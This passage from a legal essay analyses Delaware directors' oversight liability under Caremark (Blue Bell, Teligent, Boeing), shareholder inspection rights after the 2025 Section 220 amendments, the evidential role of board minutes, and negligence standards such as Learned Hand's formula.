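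Blue Bell's directors and officers therefore became the first to go through a whole trial, which ran from February to late March 2026 before Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook. He repeatedly asked the witnesses about gaps in how they had communicated food-safety concerns, including some that employees and the US Army, an important customer, had raised. At closing arguments on July 28, he asked whether a system "based on loose, unwritten expectations", which left managers to decide what to report, could satisfy the duty.

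The defendants' lawyer, James Yoch, replied that the 2019 ruling had taken the complaint's allegations as true, whereas the trial evidence showed that food-safety information did reach the board. He also argued that directors are not liable even for a complete failure of oversight unless they knew they were failing. This second argument is harder for the shareholder to answer. In *Marchand* the justices were willing to infer bad faith from the absence of a system, but directors can testify that they honestly thought informal reporting was enough. If Cook accepts such testimony, winning at trial will be much harder for shareholders than surviving a motion to dismiss.

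Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had drawn some skepticism from the court. Cook had not ruled by August 17, when Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) reported that a decision might come later in the year.

### Officers and the Teligent case

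Boards meet a few times a year, so managers usually see trouble first. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held in *McDonald's*, a suit over sexual harassment at the company, that officers owe the oversight duty too. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Lets Bankruptcy Admin Press Suit Against Ex Pharma DOs* (2025) summarises the duty as covering only an officer's own area of responsibility, where the officer must set up reporting and either deal with a red flag or report it to more senior people. At Birch, the head of battery engineering would have to act on reports of overheating, while the head of marketing ordinarily would not.

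The court also said in *McDonald's* that a red flag can concern a risk that is not central to the business. The more important the risk, the easier it is to infer bad faith when somebody fails to respond.

Shareholders rarely succeed in claims against officers because the board usually keeps control of the claim. The court dismissed the McDonald's case for this reason. The directors had tried to improve the workplace, so they faced no serious threat of liability themselves and could decide whether the company should sue the officer.

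That obstacle disappeared in the case of Teligent, a New Jersey drug company. Between 2016 and 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent it nine letters about its manufacturing and testing, most of them describing possible or actual violations. The company went bankrupt in 2021, and the bankruptcy court appointed an administrator, who took over a shareholder's suit on the company's behalf. The administrator did not need the board's permission and could read all the company's emails.

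Days after an inspection in September 2016, the chief executive asked whether the slides for the next board meeting should mention it. The chief scientific officer said no, and neither the slides nor the minutes mentioned the inspection. In 2019 a plant manager wrote "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig" in a discussion with the chief executive about closing off part of a factory before the FDA came back.

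Teligent's board had no committee for FDA compliance, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mentioned it. McCormick allowed the claim that the directors had no reporting system to proceed. She dismissed the claim that they had ignored red flags because the allegations suggested that nobody had fully told them how serious the problems were, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Worse reporting strengthens the first claim but weakens the second, since directors cannot consciously ignore warnings that never reach them.

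McCormick let the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer proceed but dismissed those against the chief financial officer. In June 2026 the remaining defendants asked for permission to seek judgment without a trial, arguing that documents proved they had not utterly failed to create a reporting system. In August McCormick refused permission on that argument, partly because a judge can seldom decide questions of motive and intention from written submissions alone. She let them seek judgment only on the argument that the administrator had sued too late.

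### Boeing in 2021 and 2026

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the suit to proceed. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The parties then settled, and the company received $237.5 million. As part of the settlement, Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors and a safety organisation reporting to that committee, and promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise.

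On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing workers removed four bolts that held the panel in place, and nobody put the bolts back. No one on the job that day had experience with these panels. The workers did not record removing the bolts, and no inspector checked the work. Shareholders sued again, and the case came back to Zurn.

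Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) describes the argument that a company that reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability. Zurn applied the ordinary test in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026) and dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. She noted that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. The safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 and had received reports on accidents, production defects, employees' concerns and efforts to fix them. The audit committee had monitored compliance with aviation rules and with Boeing's agreement to avoid prosecution over the crashes.

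The shareholders did not claim that this system was missing. They went through three years of its reports and described dozens of red flags in 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn repeated the defendants' line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and thought the shareholders' approach would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

She rejected the alleged warnings for three reasons. Some described ordinary business problems. The board knew, for instance, that Boeing had lost experienced workers in the pandemic and faced the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades". Others, such as reports of debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools, had no proven connection to the accident. Still others were too vague. The board had heard that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had opened formal compliance actions, but the complaint did not show that the board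 knew these actions concerned records of removed parts, the type of record missing in this case.

The ruling depends heavily on the distinction between a general risk and a specific warning. The accident combined defective fuselages from Spirit, repairs on the production line and inexperienced workers, all of which the directors had heard about in general terms. After the accident, the FAA identified 97 alleged violations of its rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board connected the missing bolts to "systemic nonconformance issues". The board's failure to find this problem despite so much reporting raises a fair question about the quality of its oversight, but a Caremark claim depends on whether the directors acted in bad faith. Zurn's answer to that narrower question is convincing, because directors who were trying to avoid learning about safety problems would hardly have asked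 for so many reports about them.

The vagueness point is more troubling. The shareholders would have had a much stronger case if the reports had said that workers were failing to record removed parts. The directors were therefore legally better off with reports that left this out, at least when nobody claimed that the reporting system itself was inadequate.

The shareholders also argued that the board had knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They relied on *Massey Energy* (2011), in which the chief executive of a mining company had allegedly flouted safety law to save money. Zurn rejected the comparison because the shareholders did not claim that the targets themselves were illegal, and Boeing had moved them when problems arose. In April 2022 managers forecast that they would build 38 of the planes a month by the end of the year, but by December they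 had pushed this back to mid-2023.

Because the directors faced no substantial threat of liability, Zurn held that they could decide whether to sue the thirteen officers named in the complaint. She dismissed the claims against the officers as well.

Teligent had also worked on its problems, hiring consultants to rewrite its procedures, run a mock inspection and investigate failed tests. But the complaint did not attribute any of this work to the board or show that the board had supervised it, so the work did not protect the directors at this stage. Boeing's directors, by contrast, could point to dozens of reports about what managers were trying to do.

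### A board that listens and changes nothing

Suppose Alder's safety committee meets every quarter, and for three years it hears that 10 percent of the company's batteries leave the factory without an inspection that the law requires. The directors ask questions and the secretary takes careful minutes, but the figure stays at 10 percent.

Because Alder had a reporting system, the shareholders would have to argue that the directors consciously ignored a red flag. Their chances would depend heavily on what else was in the reports.

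Directors would probably win if managers described new training and revised instructions to them every quarter. Boeing's workers certify each manufacturing step by stamping it, and the board heard for years that some workers were stamping steps incorrectly. According to a 2023 report, the problem had remained "steady" since 2021 and the company's efforts had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no red flag, because managers were looking for causes and trying new remedies. She cited an earlier ruling that claims must fail if they "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action".

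If nobody at Alder tried to stop the violation, the minutes would become evidence against the directors. They would show that the directors knew about a continuing violation and let it continue, which is close to a definition of bad faith. In *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Shapira lists "cosmetic compliance" and "willful blindness" among the things the doctrine exists to combat. A committee that receives reports only so that it can say it received them would be an example of cosmetic compliance.

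Even long inaction does not always lead to liability. FedEx agreed in 2006 to stop shipping cigarettes illegally and to pay $1,000 for each later violation. The shipments continued, and for six years its board apparently did nothing to improve compliance. In *Pettry v. Smith* (2021) the Court of Chancery found it implausible that the directors had known about the shipments, because they were a tiny part of FedEx's business. Alder's directors could not use that defence, because their minutes would show that they knew.

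The harder case is a board that approves a new plan each quarter without believing any of them will work. Its documents would look much like those of a board that keeps trying and failing. A judge might notice that the plans never had a budget or that nobody asked why the last one failed, but a shareholder would need such details before the case could proceed.

Tolerating failed efforts makes sense, because directors who had to pay whenever a remedy did not work would in effect be insuring the company against its own problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026), which reprints advice from a leading corporate law firm, concludes from *Boeing* that a good-faith effort remains strong protection if the company documents it properly. That protection gives directors a strong reason to make sure somebody is working on a known problem, but much less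 reason to check whether the work is succeeding.

### Legal risk and business risk

Alder's position would be much safer if no law required the inspection. Delaware judges apply Caremark to a board's oversight of legal compliance but almost never to its oversight of business risk. Zurn quoted an earlier judge's explanation: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may decide how much risk a company should take with its money, but they may not decide to have it break the law.

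In *Citigroup* (2009), Chancellor Chandler warned that holding directors liable for failing to monitor business risk would bring back the hindsight review that the business judgment rule exists to prevent. Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026) reports a recent decision, *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial*, which held that the oversight duty does not extend to failed investments or to wrongdoing at another company, even one to which the board had heavily exposed its own. In a 2022 cybersecurity case, the court left open a small possibility of liability for business risk alone in an extreme case, but noted that no Delaware court had ever imposed it.

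According to An, the line between business risk and legal risk probably does not hold. Public companies must disclose their significant risks and account for them properly, so a badly managed business problem often becomes a securities violation too. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), for example, the underlying wrong was self-dealing by executives, but the claim that survived a motion to dismiss was that the board had not set up adequate accounting controls. The line also blurs in the other direction. In *Pettry*, FedEx's cigarette shipments were clearly illegal, but they did not trigger liability, partly because they mattered so little to its business.

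The classification of a risk can also depend on how generally it is described. Inexperienced workers are a business problem, but if they skip a mandatory inspection, they are breaking the law. Boeing's board mostly received the risk described in general terms.

The distinction leaves a large gap in oversight liability where few rules exist. Alder's battery had passed the standard safety tests, so its directors could knowingly accept a 2 percent risk of fires without much fear of a Caremark claim, as long as no regulation required more ageing tests. The same question will arise for newer technologies, such as artificial intelligence. No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

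### Can courts judge oversight without judging substance?

The test is supposed to be about process, but An argues that since *Marchand*, judges have been asking whether the company suffered a serious disaster, whether the disaster was foreseeable, and whether the board did enough to prevent it. All three questions concern substance, and the last two require a judge to second-guess how directors ran the business.

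An's best example is the first *Boeing* case. Zurn counted the lack of a safety committee against the directors. But Boeing's board also had no committee for terrorism or pandemics, either of which could have hurt aircraft sales as badly as the crashes did, and nobody thought that suspicious. The companies Zurn mentioned as having safety committees were all airlines, not manufacturers. Directors have limited time and must choose which risks to watch. An thinks a judge who says they chose wrongly is reviewing a business judgment in hindsight.

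This is persuasive as a description, because a judge cannot say that a board neglected a central risk without deciding which risks are central. In the cases that have succeeded, however, it took little business expertise to see that an ice cream company should watch for contamination, or that a drug company needs its regulator's approval. An's worry has more force for a conglomerate with dozens of products, where a court could make almost any risk look central after that risk had caused a disaster.

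An's proposal would drop the duty to set up a monitoring system and keep only the duty to respond to red flags. Judges could then ask whether directors made an honest effort to deal with a problem they knew about. This would reduce the need for substantive review but not eliminate it, because someone would still have to decide which reports were serious enough to require a response, as Zurn did with the stamping reports.

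The change would also have ended the Blue Bell suit against the directors and most of the corresponding claims in Teligent, because in both cases managers had kept important warnings from the board. An acknowledges that relying on red flags alone would let much wrongdoing go unchallenged, and would compensate by making it easier for shareholders to sue officers, who usually see the warnings first. Moving liability toward the people who know the most makes some sense. But the change would leave directors with a reason to discourage bad news, since they could be liable only for warnings that reached them.

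## How minutes and board papers decide cases against directors

Shareholders who accuse directors of ignoring a warning need evidence that the directors received it. They usually look in the company's minutes and board papers, which the judge also reads when deciding whether the suit can proceed. Leo Strine's *Minutes Are Worth the Minutes* (2024) collects Delaware cases that these records helped decide. Strine was Delaware's Chief Justice and now works with a law firm, and his essay is partly advice to companies on how to win such cases.

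### From the demand to the motion to dismiss

Suppose Birch's technicians logged overheating batteries for a year, and its shareholders have just read about it in the news. One shareholder sends the company a demand under oath that states its purpose and describes the documents they want to see. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose, but the shareholder needs a "credible basis" for suspecting it.

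Delaware courts call this the lowest burden of proof in the state's law. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in July 2025 that pending lawsuits and investigations gave an Amazon shareholder enough reason to suspect anticompetitive conduct (Holmes, Crough and colleagues, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*). In a case against Paramount, Laster accepted news articles that relied on anonymous sources, and a divided Supreme Court upheld his decision in March 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). Reliable reports that Birch's staff had known about the overheating for a year would probably meet this burden.

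If Birch refuses, or does not answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. Otherwise Birch hands over its minutes and board papers, and the shareholder's lawyers write the complaint from them. They have little else to use, because section 220 is the only way for a derivative plaintiff to get non-public information before suing in Delaware.

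Birch then moves to dismiss. When a complaint relies on a document, the judge can read the whole document under a rule called *incorporation by reference*. The shareholder therefore can't quote an alarming sentence from a board paper and hide the next page, which describes the repair.

At this stage the judge must draw reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour, so gaps in the minutes can hurt the directors. An oversight claim depends on whether the directors made a good-faith effort, and the minutes would normally show some trace of one. If the shareholder asked for every minute on battery safety and the company produced nothing relevant, a judge can reasonably infer that the board never discussed it. The inference may be wrong, since directors sometimes talk without taking notes. But the judge is only deciding whether the claim should proceed to discovery, and the directors can correct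 the mistake later, at considerable expense.

Companies may black out irrelevant parts of the minutes, but judges have inferred that directors made no effort when the parts left readable showed no sign of it. Holmes and colleagues, who advise companies, warn that heavy redaction can hurt a motion to dismiss.

### Cases that ended early and cases that survived

General Motors sold cars with unsafe ignition switches. Several people died, the company lost more than $1 billion, and it paid a $35 million fine, the largest from a federal investigation of a vehicle recall. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2015, citing board and committee records of good-faith efforts to monitor risk, and the state Supreme Court affirmed the next year.

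The Blue Bell suit also followed several deaths, but it survived because the justices found nothing in the minutes and board papers about regular board-level monitoring of food safety. The first Boeing suit and *Hughes v. Hu* survived for similar reasons.

Strine pairs these surviving cases with several that were dismissed, in addition to General Motors. In *Richardson v. Clark* (2020), a company had to pay another $125 million to victims because its controls against money laundering were inadequate. Its directors still won dismissal because the minutes and advisers' presentations described their efforts to monitor the problem. In *ProAssurance* (2023), shareholders accused an insurer's board of keeping too little money in reserve for claims. The board's records were so complete that the shareholders did not argue that it had no monitoring system. Instead, they relied on warnings in the board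 papers, which the judge treated as evidence that the directors were paying attention.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the record, because General Motors' board may have done more about safety than Blue Bell's, and the minutes may have reflected that difference. Disney is a better test because the court considered the same conduct twice. In 2003 it refused to dismiss the suit over Ovitz's contract, partly because the minutes recorded no discussion of important terms. The directors won after the 37-day trial, where the court heard about the work committee members had done beforehand, so fuller minutes might have spared them the trial.

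Most defendants would rather settle than go through that. According to Strine, a case that survives a motion to dismiss typically has a settlement value of at least $1 million, partly because discovery is so expensive. Litigation also damages reputations.

Minutes keep some of their value if the case goes to trial. In *Orchid Cellmark* (2011), the court gave testimony more weight because the minutes supported it. A director who remembers a discussion that the minutes omit will have to explain why nobody wrote it down and why the director voted to approve the minutes without it. Judges sometimes believe the director anyway, but usually only after a trial.

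More complete minutes are not always more useful to a defendant. Strine recommends recording who attended, how long the meeting lasted, what the board decided, its main considerations and the papers it used. He generally advises against attributing views to particular directors, because naming some implies that the others said nothing. But a director who wanted to wait for more battery tests, for example, might reasonably prefer minutes that attribute that view to them.

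### Keeping emails out of reach

Good minutes have also spared companies from handing over emails and texts before a lawsuit starts. The leading case is *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019). Palantir, a software company, persuaded the trial judge that a shareholder should not see its emails, and then admitted on appeal that it had no minutes about the board decision in question. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the shareholder could have the emails. A company that records its decisions in minutes and resolutions usually won't have to produce anything else, but one that does its business by email cannot use that choice "to keep shareholders in the dark".

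In *Zendesk* (2023), by contrast, shareholders asked for emails and texts about a long process in which the software company's board had considered several deals. A magistrate, a judicial officer who hears many of these disputes, refused because the minutes, resolutions and advisers' presentations already covered the important issues. The magistrate added that minutes "are not transcripts" and do not need to be.

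In other cases, courts gave shareholders access to more documents because of specific problems with the board's formal record. Yahoo had to produce informal documents after a judge found the official record of a committee's work in a key month "decidedly sparse". Walmart's officers had told directors about an internal investigation outside the formal board materials, so the shareholders got officers' documents too. SharpSpring's minutes conflicted with what the company had told shareholders about a merger, so the court let a shareholder see draft minutes.

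Access to emails matters because people write them quickly and without a lawyer's review. A shareholder inspecting a company with thorough minutes would probably never see anything like the Teligent remark about lipstick and a pig. Strine thinks shareholders who get such messages early are much more likely to write a complaint that survives.

The restriction is defensible because searching everyone's messages is expensive, and a shareholder who has shown only a credible basis for suspicion is not yet entitled to full discovery. But emails are one of the best ways to check whether minutes are accurate, so under *Palantir* and *Zendesk* the companies with the most polished minutes were the hardest to check.

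### The 2025 amendments

The Delaware General Assembly tightened these rules in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025). Many people saw the bill as an attempt to stop companies moving to other states, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The bill replaced the open-ended phrase "books and records" with a closed list of nine kinds of document. The list includes the company's charter and bylaws, three years of annual financial statements, and questionnaires about directors' independence, but not emails. The important items for suits against directors are board and committee minutes and the papers the board received "in connection with actions taken".

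A court can now order documents by three routes:

| Documents | When they are available | What the shareholder must show |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the list | Whenever the demand is valid | A proper purpose, and documents specifically related to it |
| The "functional equivalent" of a missing item | Only if the company lacks minutes, shareholder consents, annual financial statements or, for listed companies, independence questionnaires | That the substitute is "necessary and essential" to the purpose |
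| Other specific records, such as emails | Exceptionally | A "compelling need", and clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential |

A shareholder who wants emails must now show by clear and convincing evidence that they need them, which means showing that the need is highly probable. Before the amendments, they only had to show that it was more likely than not. The company can also make the shareholder agree that everything it produces will count as part of any later complaint, including documents the complaint never mentions, which stops the shareholder from quoting selectively. Holmes and colleagues expect this to help directors most in oversight cases, by letting directors point to evidence of monitoring that the shareholder left out.

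Shareholders challenged the constitutionality of sections 1 and 3 of the bill, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Section 1 protects certain transactions in which insiders have a conflict, and section 3 sets the dates from which the new rules apply. The challenge did not target section 2, which rewrote the inspection rules.

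### How magistrates have applied the new text

The early decisions under the new Section 220 come from magistrates, and a party who disagrees can ask a judge to review them. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project* (December 2025), the shareholder wanted to value their shares. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes how the magistrate went through the statute's new list of documents to decide which ones would serve that purpose.

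Robert Moran was chief executive of Unation, an events website, and its largest outside shareholder. He had paid $6 a share, and the company later offered stock at $3. According to his complaint, the chairman had kept financial information from him even while he was running the company. Moran sued to inspect Unation's records, and the company never properly appeared in court, so Wright (2025), in *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc.*, treated his allegations as true. Wright inferred that a company that denies its own chief executive minutes and accounts probably does not have them, and ordered Unation to produce substitutes.

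The statute does not define a functional equivalent, so Wright had to define one. Alone or with other documents, the substitute must contain substantially the same information as the missing document and let a reasonable reader draw substantially the same conclusions. Tax returns, ownership tables and valuation records could together stand in for annual financial statements, but not for minutes.

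Wright also concluded that a clear description of the documents satisfies the "specific records" requirement in the third route, if the evidence shows that the shareholder needs them. The shareholder doesn't have to identify each memo by its author, date and subject line, because that would take extensive discovery just to find out what to ask for.

*Dayforce* is a harder case, because the company did appear and had produced 54 documents. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo had agreed to buy Dayforce, a payroll software company, for about $12.3 billion. Dayforce told its shareholders that no executive had discussed a job with the buyer before the deal was signed. The day after the announcement, the founder and chief executive, David Ossip, posted "This will continue to be fun!!", and news reports quoted him as saying he was not leaving. The directors also went into private session at three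 board meetings. The company's statement to shareholders described discussions in those sessions, but the minutes recorded only that the sessions took place.

In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Mitchell (not the Mitchell who wrote *Proceduralism*) found that these inconsistencies gave the shareholders a credible basis for investigating. The shareholders got the financial forecasts that the board had reviewed at four meetings, but not the emails or notes. They argued that such messages were the functional equivalent of the missing minutes, but the magistrate applied the stricter third route. They had not proved that notes of the private sessions existed, or that they needed them in addition to the formal papers.

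The shareholders relied on *Palantir* and similar cases, but Mitchell held that these could not override the new burdens. This seems a fair reading of the statute, but it means shareholders have to prove that particular messages are essential without having read them. A gap in the minutes, which once helped them get the messages, is now much less useful to them.

### What the amendments encourage

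A company still has a strong reason to keep some minutes, because if it has none, a shareholder can ask for substitutes under the second route, which is easier than the third. But it now has less reason to keep those minutes detailed. Birch's file on the battery launch contains one line recording the board's approval. Before 2025, a judge might have called that record sparse and given a shareholder access to the directors' emails. Birch can now argue that the second route is closed because it has minutes. *Dayforce* gives this argument some support, but Holmes and colleagues still advise companies to write detailed minutes to avoid disputes over functional equivalents, which suggests that they don't consider the argument safe.

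Good minutes can also get a case dismissed early, but whether they do depends on the kind of claim. As in Teligent, thin records help shareholders who allege that the board had no monitoring system but hurt those who allege that it ignored a warning. Directors who want protection from both claims would do best with minutes showing that they regularly received safety reports but giving few details of the reports' contents. Leaving out details has a drawback, though, because Boeing's and ProAssurance's directors won partly by pointing to details of how their companies had responded to problems.

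The incentives for board papers are more worrying. Suppose Alder's head of engineering sends the directors a memo estimating a 2 percent chance of a serious defect, and they vote to launch. The memo is on the statutory list. If the engineer instead emails the estimate to the chief executive, who tells the board only that testing went well, the email is not on the list. The shareholder also can't ask for a substitute for the unwritten memo, because the functional-equivalent rule covers missing minutes but not missing board papers. They would have to use the third route and prove that they need an email they may not know exists.

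The words "in connection with actions taken" may leave another gap. If the board receives a report on overheating but doesn't vote on anything, a company could argue that the report falls outside the list. This would matter greatly in oversight cases, where the complaint is usually that the board did nothing. In *Dayforce*, the magistrate ordered the company to produce forecasts from meetings held months before the merger agreement, but did so because they were essential to understanding a decision the board eventually made.

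Companies still have reasons to put warnings in board papers. A board that receives no written safety reports looks like Blue Bell's. Directors cannot easily claim to have relied on a report they never received, and officers who hide a warning may face claims themselves, as two of Teligent's did. The amendments also do not change ordinary discovery, so the email can still come out if a suit survives a motion to dismiss. An executive might still conclude, as one could after the second Boeing ruling, that regular, general reports are safer than specific ones.

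### Spotting manufactured minutes

Because companies gain so much from minutes, they have a reason to improve them after the event. Judges look for this mainly by checking when the minutes were written and when the directors approved them.

Netsmart, a software company, had a committee of directors negotiate its sale. The committee met ten times between August and November 2006 and approved the minutes of all ten meetings on December 21, after shareholders had sued. The court called this "tardy, omnibus consideration" and did not find it reassuring. Directors who approve a stack of minutes months later may have forgotten the meetings and are unlikely to read each set carefully.

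Courts also suspect that late minutes reflect hindsight. In *Columbia Pipeline* (2023), the court discounted minutes prepared after the outcome of the company's sale process was known. By then the writer knows which parts of the story need to look good. The problem is worse once a lawsuit has begun, because the writer also knows what the plaintiffs allege. In *FrontFour* (2019), the company finalised its minutes only after the plaintiff sued, so the judge treated them only as a summary of the defendants' position in the case. In *Forsythe* (2010), the author wrote the minutes a year late and had not attended the meeting.

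Judges also compare minutes with other documents, as in *SharpSpring* and *Dayforce*. An inconsistency may be innocent, since the lawyers who draft a company's statement to shareholders often did not attend the meetings. Strine suggests approving the minutes at the next meeting and basing later documents on them, which makes innocent inconsistencies less likely.

These checks might not catch Cedar, whose lawyer wrote six polished pages about a ten-minute conversation. If the lawyer finished the minutes the next morning and the board approved them at its next meeting, months before any battery caught fire, they would pass every timing check. Somebody would have to compare them with a calendar entry or an email, or question a director under oath. Until discovery begins, the amended section 220 makes those records hard to get and provides no way to question directors. Minutes that gave the meeting's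 start and finish times, as Strine's advice implies, would expose the problem, but section 220 does not specify what minutes must contain.

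## Reasonable care in negligence

A cyclist who suffers burns from one of Cedar's batteries can sue without ever seeing the minutes of Cedar's board meeting. In a negligence case, the cyclist has to prove that Cedar owed them a duty to take *reasonable care*, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused the fire, and that they suffered harm. Manufacturers clearly owe their customers such a duty, and burns clearly count as harm, so the two sides would mostly argue about breach and causation. (Many places also let customers sue over a defective product without proving carelessness.)

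A mistake is a breach only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, according to *Medical malpractice*, an article for American hospital doctors in The Hospitalist. The article compares a doctor's conduct with what a reasonably careful physician would have done. Cedar's conduct is compared with that of a reasonably careful battery maker.

### Careful decisions and reasonable ones

Suppose Alder's engineers propose a thermal fuse that would cost $1 a bicycle and prevent most fires. The directors spend a day on the proposal, hear from two consultants, record every argument, and reject the fuse because it would make the frame slightly bulkier. They would probably not be liable to their shareholders, since they informed themselves and had a rational reason. The company would probably still be liable to the cyclist, because a reasonable manufacturer would have fitted the fuse.

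Now suppose a purchasing clerk at Cedar orders batteries with the fuse only because the supplier has run out of the other kind, and nobody at Cedar thinks about fires. If reasonable care requires only the fuse, Cedar has taken reasonable care. A cyclist whose battery catches fire anyway will not win by proving that Cedar chose the right part by luck.

A court that reviewed only the decision process would favour Alder over Cedar. In negligence, what matters is the conduct, and Cedar's was better.

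### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). The *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, sank in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had checked its mooring lines and adjusted them "to their satisfaction" before moving another barge. The lines failed, six barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

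Hand upheld the finding that the two men were negligent, even though they had checked the lines and thought them safe. He also held that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

How much care an owner must take, Hand wrote, depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

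B < P × L.

Hand did not put numbers on any of these, but Alder's engineers estimated a 2 percent chance of a serious defect. If we treat the $80 million that Alder later paid as the size of the harm, the expected loss was 0.02 × $80 million, or $1.6 million. Alder should have waited if six more months of ageing tests would have cost $1 million in fees and lost sales, but launching was reasonable if missing the summer season would have cost $5 million.

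This assumes that the tests would have caught every defect. A precaution is worth only the harm it would prevent, so the answer changes if the tests would have caught half of them:

| Precaution | Cost | Fall in the chance of fires | Expected harm avoided | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that catch every defect | $1 million | 2 percentage points | $1.6 million | Yes |
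| Tests that catch half the defects | $1 million | 1 percentage point | $0.8 million | No |
| A $1 fuse on each of 200,000 bicycles | $0.2 million | 1.5 percentage points | $1.2 million | Yes |

The cyclist needs to identify only one precaution that Alder should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. The cyclist's lawyer would choose the fuse, which prevents harm worth six times its cost. If Alder's directors had discussed ageing tests for three hours but never considered a fuse, the quality of that discussion would not help the company.

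Real cases seldom have such clear figures, and judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula still helps show what the two sides disagree about and which facts would change the answer.

### When the company has written down the numbers

Written estimates can supply the figures for that argument. Without the engineers' memo, each side would hire an expert to say how likely a defect had seemed before the launch. The jurors, who would already know about the fires, might settle on 10 percent. The expected loss would be $8 million, and refusing to spend $5 million on a delay would look negligent. With the memo's estimate of 2 percent, the expected loss is $1.6 million and the same refusal looks reasonable. The memo gives the company some protection against hindsight because it was written before the fires.

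But if the delay would have cost only $1 million, the memo would help the cyclist. Alder could hardly argue that the risk was negligible when its own engineers had estimated it at 2 percent. A memo that weighs injuries against profits can also lead to punitive damages, which are awarded in addition to compensation to punish the defendant.

The court considers the probability a reasonable company would have estimated from what it knew or should have found out, and isn't bound by the figures in a memo. If Alder's engineers had reached 2 percent by leaving out their worst test results, the cyclist could argue that an honest estimate would have been 10 percent. An accurate written analysis mostly helps a company if its decision was reasonable and hurts it if the decision was not. This is a better incentive than the one section 220 gives boards to keep their papers vague.

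### Duties to test, inspect and warn

Reasonable care sometimes means following a process. The Hospitalist's examples of negligence include failing to test for a possible tumour, examine a patient adequately or refer a patient to a specialist. In these cases the doctor may have made a sensible choice on the facts they had, but should have gathered more.

A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability by staying ignorant of a risk. If a reasonable battery maker would have run ageing tests, Birch cannot defend itself by saying it ran none and so did not know the risk. Ignorance is a far stronger defence for directors facing a Caremark claim, unless they chose to remain ignorant.

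The quality of an inspection matters as well as whether it took place. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, two barges carrying coal sank in a March gale. The contracts with the coal's owners excused the barge company if it had used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy. Hand found that the record did not show this. The company had examined the pumps, but only in a "perfunctory" way, and a proper examination would have prevented the loss. A signed inspection sheet would have shown that someone checked the pumps, but not how carefully.

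The company's own standards also counted against it. Its agent in charge of upkeep testified that a barge taking on five inches of water was unseaworthy, and a crewman swore that one of these barges took on between a foot and eighteen inches a day. Hand thought the crewman credible but did not need his testimony, since the barge's pumps had failed in weather the barge should have survived.

### Industry custom

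*The T.J. Hooper* is better known for what Hand wrote about radios. The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day from Arlington, Virginia. Four other groups of barges took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse. The two tugs pulling the lost barges received neither forecast because their only radios, which were the captains' own, were not working. One captain admitted that he would have taken shelter if he had heard a report like the evening one.

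Hand gave considerable weight to the conduct of the four other crews because they were impartial experts who had faced the same choice at the same time. They did not know that the barges would sink, so their decisions were free of hindsight, unlike most expert witnesses' opinions.

The tug company's best defence was that only one towing line supplied radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a company should take them even if nobody else does. A suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers, so the tugs should have carried one.

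Hand did not have to go that far to decide the case because, as he pointed out, there was no settled custom against radios. Some companies had them and others did not. He also continued to take custom seriously. In *Carroll Towing* he left open whether barge attendants could spend the night ashore, and suggested that the harbour's custom might settle the question.

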